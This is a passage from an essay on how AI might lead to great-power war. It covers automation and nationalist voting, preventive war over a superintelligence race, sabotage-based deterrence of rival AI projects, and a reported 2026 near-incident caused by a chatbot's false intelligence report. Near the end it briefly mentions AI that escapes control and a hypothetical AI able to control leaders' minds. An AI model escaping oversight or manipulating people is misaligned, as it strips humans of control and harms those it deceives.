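The paper's best-known result is a calculation of what would have happened with fewer robots. If exposure to robots had grown 10 per cent less before the election, Trump would have lost Michigan. If it had grown 95 per cent less, he would also have lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260, though she would have won Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Trump won those three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so robots may well have changed who became president without changing many Americans' minds, but almost anything else that influenced a few voters could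 have done the same.

These results may not carry over to AI. Robots mainly displaced factory workers without degrees, particularly men, while the office workers AI has affected so far tend to be better educated. Educated people and office workers usually support the radical right less, so displaced designers and programmers may react differently. They might also react more slowly, since it's hard for people to know whether AI is the reason they didn't get a job. In three survey experiments, Zhang (2022), in *No Rage Against the Machines*, told American workers about the threat automation posed to jobs. The workers believed what they read, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

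A vote for nationalists is not always a vote for confrontation. Several of Europe's radical-right parties, including Alternative for Germany and Austria's Freedom Party, have opposed sending weapons to Ukraine. Trump campaigned in 2016 against the wars his predecessors had fought, and his first term brought a trade war with China but no war between great powers. Nationalists are probably harder to bargain with on territory and trade, but the studies of robots and voting do not measure whether nationalists are more willing to fight.

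### Financial crises and ordinary recessions

Financial crises provide broader evidence on the same step. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) collected the results of more than 800 elections in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014, a period with over 100 financial crises. Their VoxEU article *The political aftermath of financial crises* reports that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent after a crisis, mostly within five years. This is a relative increase, so a party with 6 per cent of the vote would rise to about 8 per cent.

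Funke and colleagues found no similar shift after ordinary recessions or other severe economic shocks. This counts against Ma's argument, because job losses from AI would resemble a recession more than a financial crisis. They suspect that voters see a financial crisis as inexcusable, the result of greed and favouritism, whereas a normal recession looks more like bad luck. If so, mass layoffs by a few very rich technology companies might anger voters more than an ordinary recession does. This is untested, because no such layoffs have happened yet.

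AI could also cause a financial crisis more directly. Companies around the world are spending more than a trillion dollars on AI in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. If the boom ended in a banking collapse, politics could move to the right even if AI had replaced few workers.

The effect on far-right voting also usually disappears within ten years of a crisis, as Cohen-Setton notes in his discussion of the work. In the meantime, governments tend to have smaller majorities and parliaments more parties, which makes it harder to pass reforms and perhaps also to go to war. But a decade is long enough for one bad government to do great damage, as the Nazis did after they took power in 1933.

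### Whether leaders in trouble start wars

According to the theory of diversionary war, a leader can win back support by finding an enemy abroad. The theory draws heavily on the sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, who observed that conflict with outsiders can pull a group together. Leaders may also be gambling, since a president who expects to be removed anyway has little to lose personally from a risky war, and a victory might keep him in office.

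In the bargaining model, a leader's personal benefit from war prevents a settlement only if it exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If war over a prize worth 100 would do 60 worth of damage to each side, the personal benefit would have to exceed 120, which is more than the whole prize. A leader considering war with a nuclear power is in a similar or worse position. A short quarrel with a weak country would produce the same headlines at much lower risk.

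Historians have blamed many individual wars on trouble at home. Political scientists who compared many countries, beginning with Rudolph Rummel in 1963, found hardly any connection between domestic and foreign conflict. Levy (1989), in *The Diversionary Theory of War*, attributed much of this disagreement to vague theory. Researchers doing statistical studies had lumped together very different kinds of unrest and had seldom asked which governments had a motive to distract the public. They also struggled to tell whether unrest had led to foreign conflict or the reverse. Levy pointed out that Coser never claimed an outside enemy would unite every group, and a country that is already badly divided may split further when it faces one.

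A leader's risk of losing office and the risk of an international crisis can each affect the other, so Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, estimated both effects together, using data on national leaders between 1919 and 1992. Leaders who were more likely to lose office were less likely to start a crisis, the opposite of what the diversionary theory predicts. A higher risk of crisis also made leaders more likely to lose office. Insecure leaders may have understood that a confrontation was more likely to remove them from office than to keep them there.

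The two researchers later qualified this in their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), arguing that it matters how a leader expects to lose power. A leader who expects a coup or a revolution, followed by prison, exile or death, is more likely to start a conflict than one who expects to lose an election and retire in comfort. An American president whose voters have lost their jobs to AI can expect a comfortable retirement, but the leaders of China and Russia can be less sure of one, so severe unrest in either country would be more worrying.

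Oneal and Tir (2006) examined the years from 1921 to 2001 and found that slow economic growth made democracies, but not autocracies, more likely to start a dispute in which people died. That seems to contradict the argument about violent removal from office, although slow growth and fear of a coup are different things. Oneal and Tir also found that growth was rarely slow enough to make much difference.

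A government that sees a rival leader in trouble has good reason to avoid provoking him. Leeds and Davis (1997) found signs of this among 18 industrial democracies between 1952 and 1988. Other states behaved less aggressively towards leaders who had a motive for diversion. Some leaders may therefore have wanted a quarrel and failed to get one, which would make the theory look weaker in the statistics than it is. Other states' caution would also offset part of the danger.

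The political reward for a confrontation is smaller than the theory assumes, at least in the United States. Lian and Oneal (1993) looked at 102 occasions between 1950 and 1984 when American presidents used military force. On average, the president's approval rating did not change. It rose by only two or three points when the crisis was severe or newspapers gave it a lot of attention. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, studied speeches in Congress, opinion polls and an experiment about a threat from China, and found little sign that threats from abroad reduce hostility between Republicans and Democrats. A president who hoped to unite a country angry about AI by confronting China would probably be disappointed, but he might not know that beforehand.

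### The Falklands

Writers on diversionary war cite Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, more often than any other example. In early 1982 Argentina had a military government, inflation of more than 100 per cent a year and growing protests. On 30 March police broke up a trade-union demonstration in Buenos Aires, beating protesters. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the islands, and cheering crowds filled the square where the beatings had taken place.

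The details make this sequence less convincing. The generals and admirals had begun planning the invasion in December 1981, months before the demonstration. They brought it forward after a dispute in March over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the island of South Georgia, because they feared that Britain would send reinforcements. Argentina had also claimed the islands for about 150 years, and negotiations were making no progress. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) chose this invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should explain them easily. He found little evidence that leaders in either case had acted mainly to distract the public.

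Even if Argentina's government invaded the Falklands to distract from trouble at home, it did not intend to fight a major war. It expected Britain to protest and then accept the loss. Instead, Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in about ten weeks, and General Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's government, lost power within days of the surrender. The case shows how a leader who wants an easy success can get into a war by mistake, but no other country joined the fighting, and it was far from a world war.

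### When unrest turns leaders inward

Trouble at home can also make a government more cautious abroad. It may need its soldiers to keep order and its money to buy off discontented citizens, and it may not trust an angry population with weapons. A ruler who hopes a short war will restore his authority may also weaken it further if he loses. Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 helped to set off a revolution.

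Britain's experience of machines and unrest followed this pattern. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent while real wages rose by only 14 per cent, according to figures that Frey and colleagues cite, and people worked longer hours. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, English farm labourers sent threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary leader and destroyed threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more rioting in places that had adopted more of these machines. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and Parliament extended the vote in 1832, but the government did not seek a war in Europe.

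China offers a more recent example involving a great power. *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (Fravel, 2005) found that the People's Republic had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often at times of internal danger. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, it settled borders with several neighbours because it wanted their help in controlling the frontier. After the protests of 1989, it again became more willing to compromise. Taiwan is a harder case, because China's government treats it as part of the country and could not compromise over it as quietly.

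Inward-looking governments can still contribute to a war that another country starts. With unemployment high in the 1930s, the American Congress passed Neutrality Acts to keep the country out of foreign conflicts, which gave Germany and Japan less reason to fear American intervention. A country in turmoil may also tempt an enemy. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, after revolution had thrown the Iranian army into disorder. If AI caused severe unrest in one great power, a rival might see a chance to act.

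A confrontation between great powers would also have to escalate into war, and most do not. The RAND researchers point out that leaders usually try to manage a crisis, and nuclear weapons give them a strong reason to do so.

### Multiplying the steps

A sequence of events can be very unlikely even if every step is possible. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance over the next decade that AI causes enough job loss and anger to put an aggressive nationalist movement in charge of a great power. If that happens, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the new leader starts a serious confrontation with another great power to win support at home, and a 5 per cent chance that such a confrontation becomes a world war. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent over the decade.

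Someone more pessimistic might double every figure, which gives 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.024, or 2.4 per cent, eight times as much. Two people who differ modestly about each step can therefore differ greatly about the total, even if both think the war probably won't happen. Even the lower risk would be important, because a 0.3 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people amounts to an average of 300,000 deaths.

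Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 20 per cent has to be the chance of a confrontation under a leader whom mass unemployment has brought to power, which may be quite different from the chance under an ordinary leader. Historical averages from calmer times could be too low, or too high if unrest tends to keep governments busy at home.

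Multiplying the average chances of each step can also understate the risk when the same conditions affect several steps. In a simple example, the next decade is equally likely to be calm or tense. In the calm decade the three chances are 10, 5 and 1 per cent. In the tense one, with a deep slump and bad relations between the great powers, they are 50, 35 and 9 per cent. The averages are still 30, 20 and 5 per cent. But the chance of the whole sequence is 0.005 per cent in the calm decade and about 1.6 per cent in the tense one, an average of roughly 0.8 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 per cent, less than half of that.

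| Decade | Nationalist leader comes to power | Leader starts a confrontation | Confrontation becomes a world war | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Tense | 50% | 35% | 9% | 1.6% |
| Average of the two | 30% | 20% | 5% | 0.8% |

Splitting an event into enough steps can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with an even chance each have a combined probability of about 0.1 per cent, and a sceptic can always add another. Real events can skip steps or reach the same outcome another way. For example, a leader might seek a confrontation over AI chips without any rise in unemployment, a route the chain above leaves out. On the other hand, AI would not have added every war that followed the sequence, since some would have happened anyway.

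The example is most useful for deciding where to intervene. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total. A policy that made displaced workers half as likely to bring an aggressive leader to power would therefore help as much as one that halved the danger of escalation in a crisis, but only for wars that begin with lost jobs.

### Benefits, retraining and other work

There is encouraging evidence that social policy weakens the link between job loss and extreme politics. Halikiopoulou and Vlandas (2016), in *Risks, Costs and Labour Markets*, compared countries' results in European Parliament elections. Higher unemployment went with more far-right votes where unemployment benefits were low or employers could easily dismiss people. Where benefits were generous and dismissal was difficult, unemployment made no difference. However, countries with generous benefits differ from others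 in many ways, so the benefits may not fully explain this pattern.

Studies of cuts point in the same direction. Parts of Germany that had harsher austerity before 1933 voted more heavily for the Nazis. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) found that support for the anti-EU UK Independence Party rose more in places, and among people, that lost more from British welfare cuts after 2010, and concluded that Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union without the cuts. Taking away support that people already have may anger them more than new support would please them, so raising benefits may not have an equal and opposite effect.

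Some evidence also suggests that retraining can reduce the political effects of job losses. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, studied American workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Such losses reduced the sitting president's vote, but between 2000 and 2004 they reduced it less in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. The programme covered only jobs lost to trade. A similar one for AI would need a way to decide who had lost work because of AI, which would be particularly difficult for people who were never hired in the first place.

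The scale would also be much larger. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Around 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential, so a displaced office worker might be able to do the new job but not be allowed to.

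If AI makes the economy more productive, there should be money to pay for such help. Colantone told Bocconi University that the firms adopting robots were successful and their profits could finance redistribution, whereas the industrial districts that had collapsed under foreign competition left little to share. But governments might not collect the money, and voters who have stopped believing in compensation may not reward a party for promising it.

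Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should use the gains from AI to keep people in work, for instance in care and education, rather than rely on cash payments to those who lose their jobs (Irwin and Brown summarise his essay). He reasons that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. His argument has some historical support, since Caprettini and Voth found that threshing machines caused less rioting where farm labourers could find other work nearby.

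## Shifts in power and the temptation to strike first

AI could also contribute to a war between two countries with full employment and contented voters. If one government expects AI to make a rival much stronger, it may prefer to fight while its own chances are still good. Levy stresses in his work on preventive war that particular quarrels matter less in such wars than power does.

### How an expected loss of power leads to war

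Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. Whoever wins a war this year takes both years' yield, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 10 from fighting. One state is declining but has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from fighting.

If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent next year, a war then, with only 100 left to win, will be worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to it. The rising state knows this and will offer it no more than 10 next year. Even if the rising state hands over the whole 100 this year to keep the peace, the declining state will get only 110 in total. That is less than the 130 it expects from fighting now, and it cannot rely on a promise of more next year, so it fights.

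If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 60 per cent, a war next year would be worth 50 to it. Peace can then be worth up to 150 to it, so it does not fight. It fights now only if its chance will fall below 40 per cent.

These results assume that the rising state takes all of the later surplus, which is the 20 that the two sides together save (10 each) by not fighting next year. If they split this equally, a declining state whose chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent would get 120 from peace and would still fight. If it could keep the whole 20, it would get 130 from peace, the same as from war, and would have nothing to gain by fighting. If its chance were going to fall below 20 per cent, it would fight even if it could keep the whole surplus.

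Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides have to divide minus what each could secure by fighting. When patient states are in a long rivalry, the declining state attacks if Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 points. A nuclear war would almost certainly destroy more than half of what the two sides were fighting over.

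An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. A government that keeps talking gives the other side an opportunity to attack first, which lowers the government's own chance of winning. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, no settlement is safe once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when the other side does.

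Some of the things states compete over also make their owner stronger. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Advanced computer chips may be a modern example, since a government that concedes them to a rival helps that rival build better AI and may then face larger demands.

The speed of the change also matters. A fall of 50 points over ten years is only five points a year, and a declining state can usually get enough from each year's bargain to make waiting worthwhile. But *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that extended the model to shifts lasting many periods, found that slow, persistent ones can also cause preventive war.

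### The race for superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match skilled people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass them at nearly all. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives the usual reason for expecting a sudden shift in power. AI might automate AI research, and the first country with such AI would then have a growing lead in attack and defence. If that happened within months, it could resemble the fall from 70 to 20 per cent.

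*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that this prospect alone could create an intense security dilemma between the United States and China. Some Americans already describe a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but they fear an all-out American effort would provoke it to start. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also found in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley.

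Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

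In this kind of war, leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, lists the factors that push governments towards such an attack. The newsletter Import AI drew the lesson from the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because convincing leaders that AI will change the world could also convince them that they must not come second. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that governments have little control over this, because AI companies attract investors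 by making large claims.

Some American analysts now openly discuss an attack. Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, recommended in August 2026 that the government hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) took its headline from one of the options, military strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes himself called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He also argued that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. Iran had already bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain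 in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

### Strength that is hard to count

In the worked case, both states knew exactly how far power would shift, but with AI they would have to guess. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that governments can estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. But a country may run a data centre abroad, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. A government may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy has already broken into its networks.

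Such uncertainty makes the commitment problem worse. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 60 per cent, but its intelligence service predicts a fall to 20. The declining state will start a war it would have avoided with better information. The rising state cannot correct the mistake just by denying the prediction.

A government with a real but secret advantage has the opposite problem, as Japan did before its war with Russia in 1904. The online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's reasons for war to very rapid progress in AI. It points out that if such a government used its technology on a small scale, its enemies would have a chance to study it and respond.

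### Sabotage as deterrence

A government may decide not to seek a lead if it expects its rivals to attack in response. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a theory of this kind that he developed with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, not from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment and would go to war over it, the state will not make it. In the worked case, a war now is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising state. If it gave up its project and the odds stayed at 70 to 30, the two sides could agree on a division that gave it up to 70, so it would do better to stop. On this theory, a preventive war over such an investment happens only when rivals can't be sure whether the state is making it.

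The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI depends on a similar expectation. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. In Delaney's summary, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to develop superintelligence alone. They would stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres, or even physical strikes on its computers and power supply. Because each country would know this, none would race ahead.

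Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think something close to it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to announce in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what is happening inside those centres.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A government would retaliate with nuclear weapons after an unmistakable attack, but it would sabotage an AI project because it judged that the project was advancing too fast, and two governments could honestly disagree about that. Experts also disagree about whether cyberattacks would stop such a project. The threat gives a country good reason to bury its data centres or spread its systems over many sites. If that work were nearly finished, its rival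 would have a reason to strike first, so the threat could create the temptation it is meant to remove.

Sabotage is also difficult to deter by threatening retaliation. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a country might hope to corrupt the software in American data centres or kill a researcher without anyone proving its guilt, though it could not bomb the data centres anonymously. Threatening to respond in kind is not always enough, because a country that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI industry if it can cripple the leader's. Mueller expects a major war between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the harm it would do is so obvious. Small and deniable attacks are harder to prevent, and a small conflict can grow into a large one.

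Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to knock out and to prepare for enemies' AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. Spare data centres and better backups would fit this plan, because they make an attack less rewarding without alarming other countries. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) used game theory to study the race and found that dangers both countries share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation.

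### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A country with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider the threat of such retaliation a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. If AI let one country find all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down all its missiles, the rival's threat would be empty. A rival that saw this coming might strike first, while its weapons could still reach their targets.

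Fearon thinks it very unlikely that AI could do either. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that the attacker would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. As an illustration, suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance against each weapon, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives.

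A cyberattack on the command system could avoid these odds by disabling every weapon at once. Fearon expects governments to respond by isolating such systems more thoroughly from outside networks and by using random codes printed on paper. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon is just as doubtful about a perfect defence. A country could try to get past one by adding decoys, using missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggling small bombs into enemy cities. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. North Korea has only 7 per cent as many people as the United States and far fewer warheads, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If he is right, a nuclear power could fall far behind in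 AI without facing conquest, so it would have much less reason to start a preventive war.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can predict the limits of superintelligence. They suggest, using a comparison from other writers, that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds. But he replies that analysts can no longer compare policies if they may imagine any power that the laws of physics allow, and that racing to build such an AI would make little sense either.

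The more serious gap in this reassurance is Taiwan. Fearon's argument covers attempts to conquer a nuclear power, and he accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. A world war could start there without either side planning to invade the other. But AI may help forces hide as well as help their enemies find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from RAND, advises the American military to use AI to support deception and large numbers of weapons, among other things.

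Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. Fearon also considers this more likely than a planned attack. He thinks the best protection is to make nuclear forces harder to destroy, although the resulting arms race would be expensive and create new dangers.

### Wars that look cheap

Robotic forces could also increase the danger by making war seem less destructive. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, Powell's condition requires a shift in power of more than 25 points. If robots reduced the destruction to a twentieth, a shift of just over five points would be enough.

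RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chances, reducing the economic costs, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only a little to the incentives of America's rivals. It recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and make its forces cheaper to mobilise, so that its promises to defend other countries are more credible.

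The dissertation also includes a survey of public opinion in Russia, in which robotic technology made no significant difference to support for military intervention in an imagined conflict, and moral arguments had the most influence. People in an authoritarian country may answer such questions cautiously, and one scenario can't represent every war. But the result is some evidence against the idea that the public will accept wars more readily once machines do the fighting. Leaders might still find war more attractive for military reasons, which an opinion survey cannot measure.

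Using machines instead of people can also make it easier to avoid escalation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he expected to kill about 150 people. He said the strike would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off would have been much harder if a pilot had died.

Defenders will have robots too, and Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them. If he is right, the main danger is that leaders will expect easy victories that the technology does not offer, as Van Evera argues they did before 1914. Robots would also do little to protect the attacker's cities from nuclear missiles, so they could make a war look much less destructive than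 it would be if it escalated.

### Faster progress and stolen secrets

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that a faster AI race might be safer, although most people who worry about the race want to slow it down. She thinks the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments can only guess what their rivals have. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI existed, it could help governments to predict how others would react and to notice the risks in their own plans.

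Kreps's argument depends on the assumption that rival governments can see enough of each other's progress, including test results and the scale of their computing. She accepts that a country may put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing more than its rival. In the same volume, Brundage objects that competition encourages companies to cut corners on safety and security, so faster development could cause the accidents and crises that Kreps hopes to avoid.

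The faster development Kreps proposes would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden. In the worked example of Powell's model, the declining state has no uncertainty, yet it attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall to 20 per cent in a single year. Kreps's remedy is therefore more convincing if several countries advance quickly together than if one pulls ahead.

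The United States and its rivals may well advance together. Brundage thinks that AI companies are far from being able to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their work, so other countries would not be far behind the United States. Those countries would mainly lack the computing power to adapt and run the stolen systems. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work, and put it to better use. A government with that plan would gain nothing by bombing the laboratories it was stealing from. Stokes wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first.

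Mueller points out that a country which already had AGI might also attack others to keep its monopoly. It would be the declining state, even though it was ahead, because its lead would not last. The United States was in a similar position after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and expected the Soviet Union to build them. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but their government did not start one.

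### Attacks on nuclear states

Leaders have often feared that a rival would grow too strong, as Germany's leaders did before 1914, and historians find preventive reasoning behind many wars, according to Levy. Measuring how often this reasoning causes war is harder. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that researchers need to know how leaders expected the balance of power to change, rather than how it did change.

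No country has begun a preventive war against a state that had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

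This record is reassuring but short. It covers about eighty years and fewer than a dozen nuclear powers, and few of their leaders have had reason to think that a rival might soon make their weapons useless. The nearest precedent is President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared it could undermine their deterrent. They protested, looked for ways to overcome it and later signed arms control treaties with the United States, which never built the shield. They had years to respond, but a government that believed a rival was months away from superintelligence might think it had less time.

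## False intelligence, machine advice and speed in a crisis

Governments can also come close to a war that neither side has decided to fight, because their leaders receive false information or because events move faster than they can follow. In the spring of 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and officials stopped them when aircraft were already in the air.

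### A false report about a Chinese ship

While the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US armed forces stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The mistake began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs America's commando units. According to Schuler's summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst had intelligence about the ship's cargo list and asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government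 system, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). A former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different.

The analyst then also used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The format may have done more harm than the original error. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer has some reason to be careful, but the standard format normally means that trained people have compared sources and judged how reliable each one is, so every reader could assume that somebody else had already checked the finding.

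Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found out about the chatbot and called the boarding off. If this check was routine, the procedure worked, though very late, but if it happened only because one officer was suspicious, a similar error could get through next time.

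Nearly all of this comes from four people who spoke to CNN anonymously. Schuler attributes the details about the boarding party and aircraft to two of them, and Ynet to all four. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP (The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026)). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

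One of the four sources said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The second claim is one person's judgement about a war that did not happen, and two earlier incidents give some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had picked the wrong building. Three Chinese citizens died and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two governments settled the matter with an apology and compensation.

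Neither of those errors involved AI, and the bombing did more harm than a mistaken boarding probably would have. Still, China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1999, and its warships have patrolled the nearby Gulf of Aden since 2008. If one of them had come to the ship's aid, the boarding could have turned into a battle between two nuclear powers.

AI can also produce more false alarms because it makes large searches easy. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries illegal weapons parts, and that a system correctly flags 99 per cent of those ships and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If it checks the manifests of 100,000 ships, it will flag 99 of the 100 carrying parts and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real. When analysts had time to read only a few manifests, they chose ships they already had reason to suspect, so a larger share of their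 alarms would have been real.

The American military is adopting AI faster than it is agreeing on how to check what AI produces. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. Officials have warned that mishaps could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. A rule that every report must identify the parts that came from AI would take little effort, and it might have prompted an earlier check on the ship's cargo.

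### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

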